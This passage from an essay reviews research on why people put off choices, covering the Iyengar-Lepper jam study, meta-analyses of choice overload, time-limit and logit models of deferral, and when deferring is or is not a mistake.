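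Their recommendation is reasonable for a few similar drugs that a doctor can treat as interchangeable, but many real alternatives differ more than that. The researchers left exercise out of the menus to keep the options similar, although guidelines recommend it, and they call for trials that mix drugs with other treatments. A doctor deciding between a pill and a course of exercise has to weigh quick relief against effort and side effects, which is much closer to the choice between the two CD players than anything the 402 doctors faced.

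## Do long lists of options make people choose nothing?

Altinger and colleagues showed doctors at most four drugs, and most of the other experiments so far involved one or two options. A supermarket or a pension scheme may offer dozens. Choice overload is the claim that people do worse with a long list of options than with a short one, and may choose nothing. Researchers often cite it together with decision conflict, but it is a different claim. In choice overload, people give up because there is too much to go through.

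A long list could put people off even when they feel no conflict between the options. A student with a list of 200 apartments, one of which is cheaper and closer to campus than all the others, would take that one if she found it, but she may not bother to read the list. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds another reason to give up. Suppose she doesn't know what any option is worth, has to spend effort to find out, and wants to avoid regret. The longer the list, the more she fears spending that effort on the wrong options and missing the best one. She therefore becomes less willing to search as the list grows, and if she has no indication of where to begin, she won't search a long enough list at all.

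Conflict can also occur without overload. Schelling had only two encyclopedias to compare, which is hardly too much to go through.

The effect of a long list is easy to confuse with the difficulty of choosing between close options, because a longer list usually brings the best options closer together. If each option's appeal is a random number between 0 and 100, the best option beats the second best by an average of 33 points in a list of two, 14 in a list of six, and 4 in a list of 24. Someone who leaves a shelf of 24 products empty-handed may have found the shelf tiring, or may have narrowed it down to two favorites and been unable to choose between them.

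### Twenty-four jams or six

The best-known evidence comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store. Every shopper who came up to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of the same brand. Exotic jams suited the experiment because few shoppers would already have a favorite.

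The table attracted more shoppers when it held 24 jams, but only 3% of those shoppers bought one, compared with 30% of those who saw six. The share who bought nothing rose from 70% to 97%, a much larger violation of regularity than in the CD sale. With 249 shoppers, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The big display may have drawn in curious people who had no intention of buying jam. That would lower the purchase rate among those who stopped, even if nobody felt overwhelmed. But it cannot explain the whole gap. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) reports a 12% purchase rate for six jams, which seems to count everyone who walked past. Even if every passer-by had stopped at the larger table, only 3% of them would have bought a jam.

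In another of Iyengar and Lepper's studies, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30, and could then take a box of chocolates as payment instead of money. Of those who had chosen from six, 48% took the box, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30. This is weaker evidence that long lists make people choose nothing, because everyone had already picked a chocolate and both groups then faced the same choice between a box and cash.

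### The average of 63 results

Ten years later, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The short lists averaged seven options and the long ones 34. For each experiment they calculated an effect size, the difference between the short-list and long-list groups relative to how much individuals vary. A positive number means people did worse with the longer list.

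The average effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12. If half of the people offered a short list would choose something from it, an effect of 0.02 means that about 49% would choose something from a long one. The interval corresponds to a range of about 44% to 54%.

Many of these experiments measured how satisfied people were or how much they ate. In 28 of the 63 results, the outcome was whether people chose something or how firmly they held to their choice. A rough calculation from the individual results puts the average effect in those 28 at about 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.16. This agrees with Scheibehenne and colleagues' finding that measuring choice rather than satisfaction made no difference.

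The individual results varied widely. The jam study had an effect of 0.77, while a study of sun creams with 32 participants had an effect of −0.82, in favor of the longer list. Chance explained only about a third of the variation between results, and most of the rest came from a few extreme studies. When Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, little unexplained variation remained and the average was still close to zero.

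Scheibehenne had also tried to repeat the jam study in an upscale German supermarket. With 504 shoppers, about twice as many as in the original, he found an effect of 0.02. The longer list also showed no disadvantage in similar experiments with chocolates and jelly beans. Differences between German and American shoppers probably don't explain the failure to replicate, because closely matched experiments in the two countries gave similar results.

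Publication probably made the effect look larger than it is. Effect sizes in journals were 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. That is a difference of about 13 percentage points when around half of people choose something. More recent studies also tended to find less overload.

Evidence from real shops and workplaces is mixed too. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite some cases in which stores sold more after cutting the number of products, but in many others sales fell or stayed the same. In a 2004 study, Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang found that when companies offered more pension plans, a smaller share of employees joined any of them. Those companies may also differ in other ways that affect whether employees join.

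### When a long list might put people off

An average effect near zero could mean that the length of a list never matters, or that longer lists help some people and hinder others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, argue that the effect depends on the circumstances. They analyzed 99 results from 53 papers, with 7,202 participants, and found four conditions that make overload more likely.

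| Condition | When overload is more likely |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the menu | The options are hard to compare |
| Difficulty of the task | People have little time, for example |
| Uncertainty about preferences | People do not know how to weigh the features |
| Goal | People want to spend little effort, or are not set on buying |

Each condition had a statistically significant effect. After accounting for the conditions, Chernev and colleagues found that a longer list also had a significant overall effect. They found that choice deferral gave much the same results as the other usual measures of overload, such as satisfaction and regret.

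The two meta-analyses differ partly because they estimate different things. Suppose a longer list has an effect of 0.3 in half of the experiments, where the options are hard to compare, and −0.3 in the other half, where they are easy to compare. The plain average is zero, but a researcher who analyzes the two groups separately finds a clear effect in each. The overall effect she reports then depends on how difficult she assumes a typical choice is. One analysis can therefore correctly report a significant overall effect while the other correctly reports an average of zero.

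Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for such conditions too, but they could test only those they could code for every experiment, such as the country and the length of the longer list. They discussed time pressure and difficult trade-offs but left them out of the calculation. Chernev and colleagues could presumably include more of these differences because they used four broad headings. The two groups were already in dispute in 2010, when Chernev and his co-authors published a comment in the same journal issue as the meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, who responded in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010)*.

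Both sides agree that people who are experts, or who already know what they want, do better with more options, as Scheibehenne and colleagues also found. This fits either explanation, because someone looking for apricot jam can ignore the other 23 jars and has no trouble choosing between them.

A weakness of the four conditions is that Chernev and colleagues identified them from the same literature whose mixed results the conditions explain. New experiments that vary one condition at a time, with preregistered predictions, would be a stronger test. Some of the existing tests are small. Gao and Simonson (2008), for example, found that a longer list put people off when they picked some jelly beans and then decided whether to buy, but encouraged them when they decided whether to buy first. Each version had only 43 participants.

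Tversky and Shafir, as well as Dhar, thought that two of the conditions, options that are hard to compare and uncertainty about preferences, made people defer even with only two options. Some of what researchers call overload may therefore be decision conflict in a longer list. Decision conflict may also explain why, in an experiment by Scheibehenne and colleagues, a long list of charities put people off when they knew they would have to justify their choice.

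Findings on time pressure suggest that overload from long lists and deferral between two options are not always the same. Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure reduced deferral between two closely matched options, whereas Chernev and colleagues list difficult tasks, such as choosing in a hurry, among the things that make overload worse. The comparison is loose because the experiments on long lists and time pressure that Scheibehenne and colleagues describe measured satisfaction, not deferral. Complex options can also increase deferral without a long list. In *Description-experience gap in choice deferral*, people who read descriptions of gambles deferred more when each gamble had many possible payoffs, but people who learned about them by sampling did not.

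### How many people should have chosen something?

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Dean and colleagues still describe the evidence on choice overload as inconclusive. They think the usual test misses many cases because it counts overload only if more people choose nothing from the long list than from the short one. But if people maximize value, the share who choose nothing should fall as the list grows, often by a lot.

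Dean and colleagues illustrate this with the jams. If 12% of people buy from a table of six, and each person's liking for one jam is independent of her liking for the others, then about 2% of people like any particular jam enough to buy it. With 24 jams, about 40% should find one to buy. If only 15% did, the usual test would find no overload, although most of the expected buyers would have bought nothing. Dean and colleagues admit that independence is a strong assumption. Many shoppers don't want any jam, however many flavors are on the table.

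A second example doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a fifth of people choose each of three options when it is offered alone, and two fifths choose something when any two are offered. The people who like one option must then be different from those who like another, because otherwise a pair would attract fewer than two fifths. When all three are offered, at least three fifths should choose something. If only half do, overload has put some people off, even though more people choose something than when two were offered.

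This standard can detect smaller effects, but it also changes the question. A shop that sells to half of its customers with a longer list, instead of two fifths with a shorter one, has gained from the longer list regardless of the result of Dean and colleagues' test. Their argument is a reason to think that length may sometimes matter, but it does not make it more likely that a shop would sell more by offering less.

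They also found that little of the research measures choosing nothing. Of the studies in the two meta-analyses and others they found through Google Scholar, only 32, from 19 papers, measured overload by whether people chose a default. Twenty of these compared the long list with a single short one. If that short list left out the option most people wanted, few would have chosen anything from it, and the long list would look good in comparison.

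### Overload without trade-offs

To try out their tests, Dean and colleagues designed a task that they expected to cause overload. In each decision, the 1,832 participants could take a default of seven points or choose a sum written out in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two", and receive its total in points. Each point was worth 50 cents. Only two of the 12 sums were worth more than the default, at eight and ten points. Each participant saw nine short menus, with the default and one or two sums, and one menu with the default and all 12 sums. One of the ten decisions, drawn at random, determined the payment.

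Participants took the default 22.3% of the time when they saw all 12 sums, compared with an average of 70.7% on the short menus. Most short menus contained nothing better than the default, so taking it was the right answer. The usual comparison of averages, which would suggest that a long list makes people choose more, is therefore misleading. The pattern was different for menus that did contain a better sum.

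| Sums on the menu besides the default | Decisions | Took the default |
|---|---|---|
| One better than the default | 395 | 9.6% |
| One better, and one no better | 4,241 | 16.2% |
| Both of the better ones | 202 | 11.4% |
| All 12 | 1,832 | 22.3% |

The share who took the default more than doubled between the first row and the last, which violates regularity, even though a better sum was always available. However, a researcher who compared the full menu with one short menu picked at random would have found statistically significant evidence of overload only 19% of the time.

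Decision conflict is an unlikely cause. Only points matter, so choosing between the sums involves no trade-offs, and anyone who has worked them out knows which is best. Adding the other good sum made little difference, while adding a poor one raised the share who took the default by nearly seven percentage points. In Dhar's studies, adding an inferior product instead made people more likely to buy. His students could probably see immediately that the product was inferior, while people here had to do the arithmetic to find out that a sum was poor.

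The possible gain may not have been worth the extra effort. The best sum paid $1.50 more than the default, but each decision had a one in ten chance of counting, so finding that sum was worth about 15 cents on average. Dean and colleagues accept that people may have sensibly decided not to work through the sums. They still call the result overload, because they define overload by what people choose, whatever the reason.

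Dean and colleagues do not claim that their experiment shows how common overload is, since they picked a task likely to produce it. The default was also attractive, because it was worth more than most of the sums and participants could see its value immediately. In a 2023 experiment by Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, people chose from every possible menu of six lotteries, with a default that was obviously worse than any of them. Neither the original analysis nor Dean and colleagues' tests found any overload.

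## How could difficulty in choosing lead to deferral?

Tversky and Shafir thought people defer because they lack a reason to choose one option over another, and Dhar thought they defer because the options are close in attractiveness. Neither explained in detail how difficulty in choosing leads someone to choose nothing. Later researchers built mathematical models of that step that make different predictions for three menus: one good option, two equally good options, and a good option beside a poor one.

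### Running out of time

Psychologists often model a decision as a race between options. The person considers one feature at a time, and each thought adds some support to each option. The person chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold. Because attention wanders, the same menu can lead to different choices on different days, but the person always chooses something unless the race is stopped.

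Bhatia and Mullett stop the decision process with a time limit, an idea they take from a 2009 paper by Jessup and colleagues. If no option has reached the threshold by then, the person defers. The person doesn't have to set the limit on purpose, because the mathematics is the same if something distracts them at a random moment and they walk away.

Consider again the film that scores 7 for excitement and 3 for information, written (7, 3). At each moment the viewer thinks about one of the two features, more often the one that the films on the menu have more of. The film's support then changes as follows:

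support now = 0.8 × its support a moment ago − 0.01 × the rival's support a moment ago + √(score on the feature in mind) + a little noise

The 0.8 means that a fifth of the support fades at each moment. The 0.01, called inhibition, means that support for each film slightly reduces support for the other. Bhatia and Mullett use these settings, with a threshold of 10.

When (7, 3) is the only film, the viewer thinks about excitement 57% of the time, and the film gains 2.25 on average at each moment. Ignoring the noise, its support is 2.25 after one moment and 4.05 after two, and it passes 10 at the tenth moment. If (3, 7) is also available, she thinks about both features equally often, so each film's average gain falls to 2.19, and the films also inhibit each other. Each film now needs 14 moments to pass 10. A viewer who gives up after 12 would choose the film when it is the only one but defer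 when there are two.

If the second film is a tenth as good, at (0.3, 0.7), she takes the first film after 11 moments. The table compares these times with how often the model defers in simulations, where attention varies at random and the limit is 10 moments.

| Menu | Moment when average support reaches 10 | Deferred in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) alone | 10th | about 77% |
| (7, 3) and (3, 7) | 14th | 85% |
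| (7, 3) and (0.3, 0.7) | 11th | 81% |

The 77% for (7, 3) alone is an inference, because Bhatia and Mullett did not simulate a single film. They got 77% when they simulated the last menu without inhibition. The film at (0.3, 0.7) is too weak ever to reach the threshold, and without inhibition it hardly affects the film at (7, 3), so (7, 3) alone should give about the same result.

Without inhibition, however, the model defers 71% of the time when both good films are available, less often than with one film, because the second film adds another chance that something wins in time. Whether the model predicts Schelling's behavior in the bookstore therefore depends on a 1% inhibition, which nobody has measured.

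The difference between the last two menus is also fragile. When Bhatia and Mullett raise the limit to 12 moments, they report 38% deferral for the good film beside the poor one and 45% for the two good films. Elsewhere in the article, they give 36% for the two good films with the same settings. If 36% is right, a poor rival causes slightly more deferral than a good one.

### What the time limit explains

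Bhatia and Mullett check the model against eight findings from earlier experiments. Five are about which menus make people defer.

| Menu with less deferral | Menu with more deferral | Deferral in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One option dominates the other | Neither option dominates | 82% and 92% |
| Two better options | Two worse options | 85% and 97% |
| Options of unequal appeal | Options of equal appeal, with the same average | 77% and 85% |
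| Options share their bad features and differ in their good ones | Options share their good features and differ in their bad ones | 85% and 92% |
| More of the options' features can be compared directly | Fewer can | 78% and 88% |

The model gets the direction of each effect right because anything that slows the race makes the viewer more likely to run out of time. Adding a dominated film makes the better film win sooner, because both are strong on the same feature and the viewer therefore thinks about that feature more often. The model's percentages are far higher than those in real experiments, as Bhatia and Mullett acknowledge. They took most of the settings from an earlier model of Bhatia's that had nothing to do with deferral, so they had little room to tune them to fit the results.

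The model also reproduces the remaining three findings, which come from Dhar and Simonson's 2003 article and concern which options lose buyers when people may choose nothing. But Evangelidis confirmed only some of that article's hypotheses in nine replications, so reproducing these findings is weaker support for the model than it was in 2016.

The decision times are better evidence, because Bhatia and Mullett predicted them before anyone had examined them in detail. If people defer when their time runs out, four things should follow, whatever happens during the race:

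- Pairs that people defer on when they can are the pairs that take them longest when they have to choose.
- People choose faster when they are allowed to defer, because the limit cuts off the slow decisions.
- They are also faster overall, counting both choices and deferrals.
- When deferring is allowed, choosing takes less time than deferring.

To test this, the researchers asked 58 people to rate 100 popular films and then choose between the films in 100 pairs. Everyone saw each pair twice, once with the option to defer and once without. Without mentioning time, the researchers told participants to press the up arrow if they could not decide which film they preferred. Participants did so for 23% of the pairs.

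| Situation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Had to choose, and deferred on the same pair when allowed | 2.58 seconds |
| Had to choose, and did not defer on the same pair when allowed | 1.87 seconds |
| Could defer, but chose a film | 1.52 seconds |
| Could defer, and did | 1.73 seconds |

All four predictions held. Some of them would follow from almost any theory, since people who skip the hard pairs will be quicker on the rest. But skipping does not explain all of the increase in speed. On the pairs where they did not defer, participants took 1.87 seconds when they had to choose and 1.52 seconds when they were allowed to defer, as one would expect if they were limiting the time they spent on each choice.

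Bhatia and Mullett also estimated a time limit for each of the 49 people who deferred more than once. The typical limit averaged about 3.5 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds to reach a decision. After allowing for its extra complexity, the time-limit model described 68% of the 49 better than a model in which deferral is unrelated to time. That is a weak test, and they did not compare the time-limit model with one in which people defer because they dislike both films.

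Dhar and Nowlis found that people in a hurry deferred less when the options were closely matched, but this account predicts that a shorter time limit makes people defer more. The model can explain this finding only if people in a hurry also lower the threshold of support they need to choose. Bhatia and Mullett suggest that people adjust the threshold to how much is at stake. If people raise it for important decisions, that would explain why Krijnen and colleagues found more deferral for them.

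### A value of deferring that depends on the menu

Gerasimou leaves out the process of deciding and changes the logit instead. He replaces the fixed value of choosing nothing with D(menu), a number that represents how hard the choice is and can differ from one menu to another:

share choosing A = u(A) / [total u of the options + D(menu)]

In this general form, D can be any number for any menu, so the formula can match any rate of deferral. Its only real restriction, kept from the ordinary logit, is that the ratio between two options' shares stays the same whatever else is on the menu.

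To get predictions, Gerasimou calculates D from the options themselves. In the simplest case, which he calls the quadratic logit, each option has a value v, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total value, squared:

share choosing A = [v(A) / total v of the options]²

Suppose someone picks a favorite insurance plan in the morning, picks again in the evening without regard to her first choice, and buys a plan only if she picked the same one both times. Her chance of buying a given plan is then the square of its share in a single round. For two options, squaring the shares is the same as setting u to v² and D to 2 × v(A) × v(B), so D grows with the value of both options.

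| Menu | Chooses the first option | Chooses the second | Defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option worth 10 | 100% | – | 0% |
| Two options worth 10 each | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| One worth 10 and one worth 1 | 82.6% | 0.8% | 16.5% |

A good second option therefore raises deferral much more than a poor one does. In the model, deferral can also rise and then fall as a menu grows. In an example from Gerasimou, about 2% of people defer when the options are worth 10 and 0.1. Adding one worth 9.9 raises this to about 50%, because there are now two close rivals. Adding another worth 100 lowers it to 29%, because one option is now clearly the best. He presents this as an explanation of why long lists put people off in some experiments but not in others.

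In this model, deferral depends only on the ratio of the options' values, which causes two problems. The model predicts that people are as likely to turn down two terrible films, worth 1 each, as two excellent ones, worth 10 each. It also doesn't account for how the options differ. In Savage's example, it predicts that about half of travellers would put off choosing between Rome and Rome with a free drink, although nobody should hesitate.

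In the model, nobody defers when there is only one option, so it also cannot fit the CD sale, where a third of students waited when they could buy only the Sony. It could not explain a drop in waiting like the one when the inferior Aiwa was added, though that drop may have been chance.

### Testing the logit on the film choices

For each of the 100 pairs in the film experiment, Gerasimou used people's ratings to compare the quadratic logit with three other models. One was the power logit, which raises the shares to whatever power fits best instead of always squaring them. The others were ordinary logits, one that gives deferring a fixed value and one that gives it a random value.

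The ordinary logit with a fixed value gave the closest fit for 85 of the 100 pairs. It has three adjustable parameters, while the power logit has two and the quadratic logit has one. Under one standard penalty for complexity, it still came first for 75 pairs, and the power and quadratic logits together came first for 18. Under another, the counts were 60 and 34.

Gerasimou also emphasizes how often each model gave the highest probability to what the person actually did. The power logit did so 41.6% of the time and the ordinary logit with a fixed value 35.6%. Both figures are strangely low. Participants chose a film 77% of the time, and when they did, they took the one they had rated higher 83% of the time. Always predicting the higher-rated film should therefore be right about 64% of the time when the ratings differ. Since every model does worse than this simple rule, it is hard to conclude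 much from comparing them.

He also tested how well the models predicted choices for a pair they had not been fitted to. The ordinary logit did better on 68 of the pairs and the power logit on 17, with 15 ties.

The data show limited signs that difficulty in choosing contributes to deferral. If people defer on bad films because the films are bad and on good films because they are torn between them, the power logit should do relatively better when both films are good. Under one of the complexity penalties, the ordinary logit beat the power logit for 92% of the pairs with lower average ratings and 74% of those with higher ones. The power logit therefore did relatively better on good films, but the ordinary logit still beat it for most of those pairs, where difficulty in choosing should matter most.

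### Nothing good enough

A simpler explanation is that people have a minimum standard and defer when no option meets it. Suppose each of two good films meets a viewer's standard on 60% of evenings. If only one is available, she defers on 40% of evenings. If both are available, she defers only when both fail. That happens on 16% of evenings (40% × 40%) if her opinions of them are unrelated, but still on 40% if she always rejects both for the same reason, such as being too tired for any film. Under a minimum standard alone, as under value maximization, adding an option can never increase deferral.

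White, Hoffrage and Reisen, whose 2015 article separated absolute evaluation from relative comparison, propose a model that uses both a standard and a comparison. As Bhatia and Mullett describe it, a person judges how good the options are in one stage and how they compare in another, and she defers if the options fall short in either. In the example, both good films meet the standard on 36% of evenings. Suppose the viewer can never choose between them on those evenings but can easily choose between a good film and a poor one.

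| Menu | Defers with a standard only | Defers with a standard and a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One good film | 40% | 40% |
| Two equally good films | 16% | 52% |
| A good film and a poor one | 36% | 36% |

The last column has the same order as the CD sale, where students waited most often when the good Aiwa was added and least often when the inferior one was. The other two models do not produce that order with the settings shown here. A second good film raises deferral only if she fails to choose on more than two thirds of the evenings when both films are good enough. Below that, she is more likely to watch something with two films than with one, even if she is often torn.

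### Telling the two reasons apart

Changing the value of the options is one way to test why people defer. If they defer because no option meets their minimum standard, they should defer less when both options improve by the same amount. If they defer because they cannot tell which option is better, they should defer less when the options differ more in value but their average value stays the same.

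Bhatia and Mullett found both patterns in the film choices. A one-point increase in the two films' average rating roughly halved the odds of deferring, and a one-point increase in the difference between their ratings cut the odds by about 30%. The effect of the average is striking because participants were told to defer if they could not decide, not if they disliked both films.

Decision times can also help distinguish a minimum standard from a time limit. With a minimum standard, people should turn down a terrible menu quickly and take longer to turn down one that is nearly good enough. With a time limit, they should be slower to defer on poor menus. Suppose a viewer's time limit is one, three or five seconds, each equally often. If a good menu takes her two seconds to decide on, she defers only when her limit is one second, so her deferrals take one second. If a poor menu takes her four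 seconds, she also defers when her limit is three, so her deferrals take two seconds on average.

In *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral*, Su, Leng and Shenhav asked 56 people to rate 210 products and then showed them 80 or 100 sets of those products. For each set, participants said whether they would choose now or later, knowing that they would have to return to the sets they put off. Even so, 45 of the participants deferred, on about 20% of the sets.

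The numbers of participants match those in *Decide To Defer*, so this is probably the same experiment and not separate evidence that average value predicts deferral best. The poster adds that people deferred more early in the experiment and that, among participants willing to defer, deferrals were quicker for low-value sets than for high-value ones. That difference in speed fits a minimum standard and not a time limit. Su and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of race, in which support builds towards either deferring or deciding. It builds faster the further the value of the whole set is from the person's standard, so people respond fastest to sets far above or far below it.

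This evidence is tentative. It comes from a poster, and only 17 people deferred on more than about a fifth of the sets.

In work that was still under way, Su and colleagues asked people to remove the product they liked least, and participants tended to defer on high-value sets. This complicates the idea that people defer on bad options because they are bad. Giving up one of several good products is unpleasant, much as picking one of several bad ones is. Deferral may depend on how well the set suits the task, in which case people would use a different standard for rejecting than for choosing.

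### When people may answer that they cannot decide

Researchers can also write each explanation as an equation and see which one best predicts a person's answers. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) did this with hypothetical choices between two patients who needed a kidney. The patients differed in age, number of drinks a week and number of young dependents. Some participants had to pick a patient, while others could also answer "flip a coin".

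A pilot study first tested whether people flip the coin only when the patients seem equal to them. It had 15 questions. 60 people had to choose a patient, and 62 could flip the coin instead, which they did 30% of the time. Those who had to choose gave the more popular patient 83% of their votes. If the coin-flippers had no preference, leaving out their coin flips or splitting them evenly between the patients should also give about 83%. Leaving them out gives 89%, and splitting them gives 77%.

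The two groups would match if about 71% of the coin-flippers leaned towards the more popular patient. Many of them apparently had a slight preference they did not want to act on. For example, most participants who could flip a coin between a patient who had three drinks a week and an otherwise identical one who had four preferred to do so, but those who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less.

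In the main study, each person made 40 decisions. The researchers fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The table covers the 106 people who could flip the coin and did so at least once.

| Model of when people flip the coin | People for whom it was best |
|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 |
| The patients differ a lot in value | 11 |
| Both patients have low value | 8 |
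| Both patients have high value | 22 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |
| Ordinary logit | 5 |
| At random | 1 |
| Neural network, with no theory of why | 30 |

The model in which people flip the coin because neither patient is better in every respect is the closest to decision conflict as Tversky and Shafir described it, but it did not fit any participant best. This is weak evidence against their explanation because, as McElfresh and colleagues point out, the equation is only one way of expressing conflict. It uses only the feature on which a patient compares worst. With three randomly generated features, one patient beats the other on all of them only about a quarter of the time, so a strict version of the model would have people flip the coin for most pairs.

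No other explanation was clearly best either. For a typical participant, the model based on closeness gave the actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 44% for the model based on two high-value patients, 39% for the conflict model, and 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. With only 20 test answers per person, which model predicted best for any individual may often be a matter of luck. The neural network predicted best for the most people, but for the typical participant it did slightly worse than guessing.

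Flipping a coin is also different from deferring, because one of the patients still receives the kidney. That may explain why so few people flipped it when both patients had low value, even though low value strongly predicted deferral for films and products. Someone who dislikes two films can watch neither, but refusing both patients would waste the kidney. Those who flipped the coin for two high-value patients may have thought it was fair.

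### If a second option does not raise deferral

The 40 replications by Evangelidis and colleagues cast doubt on whether adding a good option generally makes people defer more. If it does not, the minimum-standard explanation is the easiest to defend. It predicts that adding an option will reduce deferral when the options appeal to different people and leave it about the same when the same people reject both. For example, someone who has no use for a CD player will turn down both the Sony and the Aiwa.

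The replications are also consistent with a time limit, though partly because the model is so flexible. In the model, a second good film lowers deferral from 77% to 71% without inhibition and raises it to 85% with the usual 1% inhibition, so some value in between would leave deferral unchanged. The replications therefore cannot refute the model, but they remove one reason to believe in inhibition. The model's predictions about decision times do not depend on inhibition.

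The power logit is the hardest model to reconcile with the replications. It predicts that nobody defers when offered a single option, so any deferral between two options is an increase. Gerasimou could reply that the model applies only to people who would accept either option alone, and the replications may have included many who would not. His general formula is still compatible with the results, but if D is the same for every menu, it becomes the ordinary logit, which doesn't include difficulty in choosing.

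Dhar's idea that people defer more when options are close in value could still be right. It would fit the replications if, say, 30% of people deferred with one option, 30% with two close ones and 20% with two unequal ones. In Bhatia and Mullett's film choices, people did defer more on pairs they rated alike. But they always saw two films, so the data cannot show whether they would have deferred less with only one.

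## When is deferring a mistake?

Deferring is not a mistake when all the options are bad. Schelling's case is more difficult. He would have been happy with either of two encyclopedias, but because the store had both, he didn't buy one.

Value maximization implies that he made a mistake, because a second encyclopedia cannot make going home his best option. Suppose each encyclopedia is worth 80 to him and keeping his money is worth 50. Going home leaves him 30 worse off than if he had tossed a coin and bought one. He would also have been better off if the bookseller had hidden one of the encyclopedias.

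This is regularity applied to one person. Experimenters who show each person only one menu can't observe this reversal in any one person. But if waiting really rose by 12 points in the CD sale, at least 12 people in 100 would buy from the smaller menu and wait when shown the larger one.

The argument assumes that choosing nothing has a fixed place in Schelling's ranking, like a third book. Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024) instead treats choosing nothing as making no choice. One of the paper's conditions for rational choice, contraction consistency, requires that whatever a person would choose from a large menu, she would also choose from any smaller menu that contains it. If "nothing" is an option, Schelling violates this condition, because he picks it from the large menu and not from the small one. On the paper's reading, he violates only decisiveness,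 the requirement to choose something from every menu, and the choices he does make are consistent.

Deferring was defensible if he learned something from the second book about what else was for sale, had something to gain by finding out which book was better, or could not rank the two.

### What a shopper can learn from a second offer

Suppose a shopper thinks bargains are equally likely to be common this month, with 80% of CD players well priced, or rare, with only 20% well priced. Buying a well-priced player today is worth 10 to her. Waiting is worth 12 if bargains are common, because she will find something slightly better, and 0 if they are rare.

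| What she sees | Chance that bargains are common | Value of waiting | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bargain | 80% | 9.6 | Buy |
| Two bargains | 94% | 11.3 | Wait |
| One bargain and one player at full price | 50% | 6 | Buy |

She buys the Sony when it is the only player and waits when there is a good Aiwa beside it, and she is maximizing value both times. Among many such shoppers with slightly different values, the share who wait would rank the situations in the same order as in the CD sale.

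The argument against deferral therefore needs a restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, defenders of consistency conditions reply to some counterexamples that the conditions apply only when a change in the menu tells the person nothing new about the options. According to the same note, it may be impossible to tell which changes are informative without already relying on such a condition. This doubt is reasonable, because people can excuse almost any reversal afterwards by claiming to have learned something from the menu.

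This defense works for the CD sale but not for Dhar's second study or the pen study, where the menu gave students no information about later offers. That assumes the results of those two studies are real.

### When finding out is worth the delay

Someone may also defer to find out more, which is a mistake if the expected gain is smaller than the loss from waiting. Suppose a homeowner has two plans for a new kitchen, worth 100 and 98 to her, and each day without a kitchen reduces that value by 5. She could spend a day asking another builder, with an even chance of getting a plan worth 104. Even if she got it, she would gain 4 over her best current plan and lose 5 by waiting.

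Suppose someone can choose now between two plans worth 100 and 98 to her, or spend a day searching, with a 50% chance of finding a plan worth 104. The search gains her 2 on average, because she can still take the plan worth 100 if it fails. If she loses 5 by waiting, deferring leaves her 3 worse off on average. Deferring would be a mistake even if she were certain to find the better plan, because she would gain only 4. Spending the day deciding between the two plans she has would also be a mistake, because picking the wrong one would lose her only 2.

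Now suppose the two plans have equal expected value, but one is actually better by 10 and nobody knows which. If she picks blindly, she gets the worse plan half the time, so she loses 5 on average compared with knowing which is better. Finding out is therefore worth 5, and an inquiry that costs 3 leaves her 2 ahead. If the inquiry identifies the better plan only four times in five, she still loses 2 on average, so the inquiry is worth 3 and she breaks even.

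In both examples she starts with two plans that look about equally good. In the first she knows they are nearly equal, so she should pick one quickly. In the second she only expects them to be equal, and the possible difference may justify a delay.

The second example also weakens the argument against Schelling. If only one builder had made an offer, and his plan was well worth having even if it turned out to be the worse of the two, she would have nothing to find out and should accept at once. With two offers, she should delay to find out which plan is better. She can therefore defer more from the larger menu and still maximize value, because deferring keeps both plans available and becomes more valuable when a plan is added. This is a sensible reason for the value of deferring to depend on the menu, as it does in Gerasimou's models.

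A person choosing between two options should not keep examining them forever. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) works out when to stop if the options' values are unknown. If she doesn't know how much the values differ, the lead that one option needs before she should choose it shrinks towards zero as time passes.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two kitchen plans. There is an even chance that one is better by 10, and otherwise they are equal. A day's inquiry costs 1 and, if the plans differ, has an even chance of revealing which is better. She therefore has a one in four chance of finding the better plan on the first day. Finding it is worth 5, because a random pick would get it half the time anyway. The first day is worth 1.25, so she should inquire. If she finds nothing, the chance that the plans differ drops from a half to a third. A second day is then worth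 only 0.83, so deferring again would be a mistake and she should pick either plan. If she had known from the start that one plan was better by 10, but not which, each day would have been worth 2.50, and she should have continued until she found out.

Once she has stopped, she should still take one of the plans. In Bhatia and Mullett's model, people whose time runs out choose nothing, which is a mistake if they would prefer either option to nothing. The value of information can justify putting off a decision, but not abandoning it, as Schelling apparently did.

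The defense also fits some of the experiments badly. Few of Dhar's students deferred to get more information, and people in Tversky and Shafir's search study would have learned nothing from the extra gamble about the two they already had.

### Neither better, yet not equal

Schelling may have had nothing left to learn about the books and still been unable to rank them. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. If someone's preferences are incomplete, neither is true for at least one pair of options.

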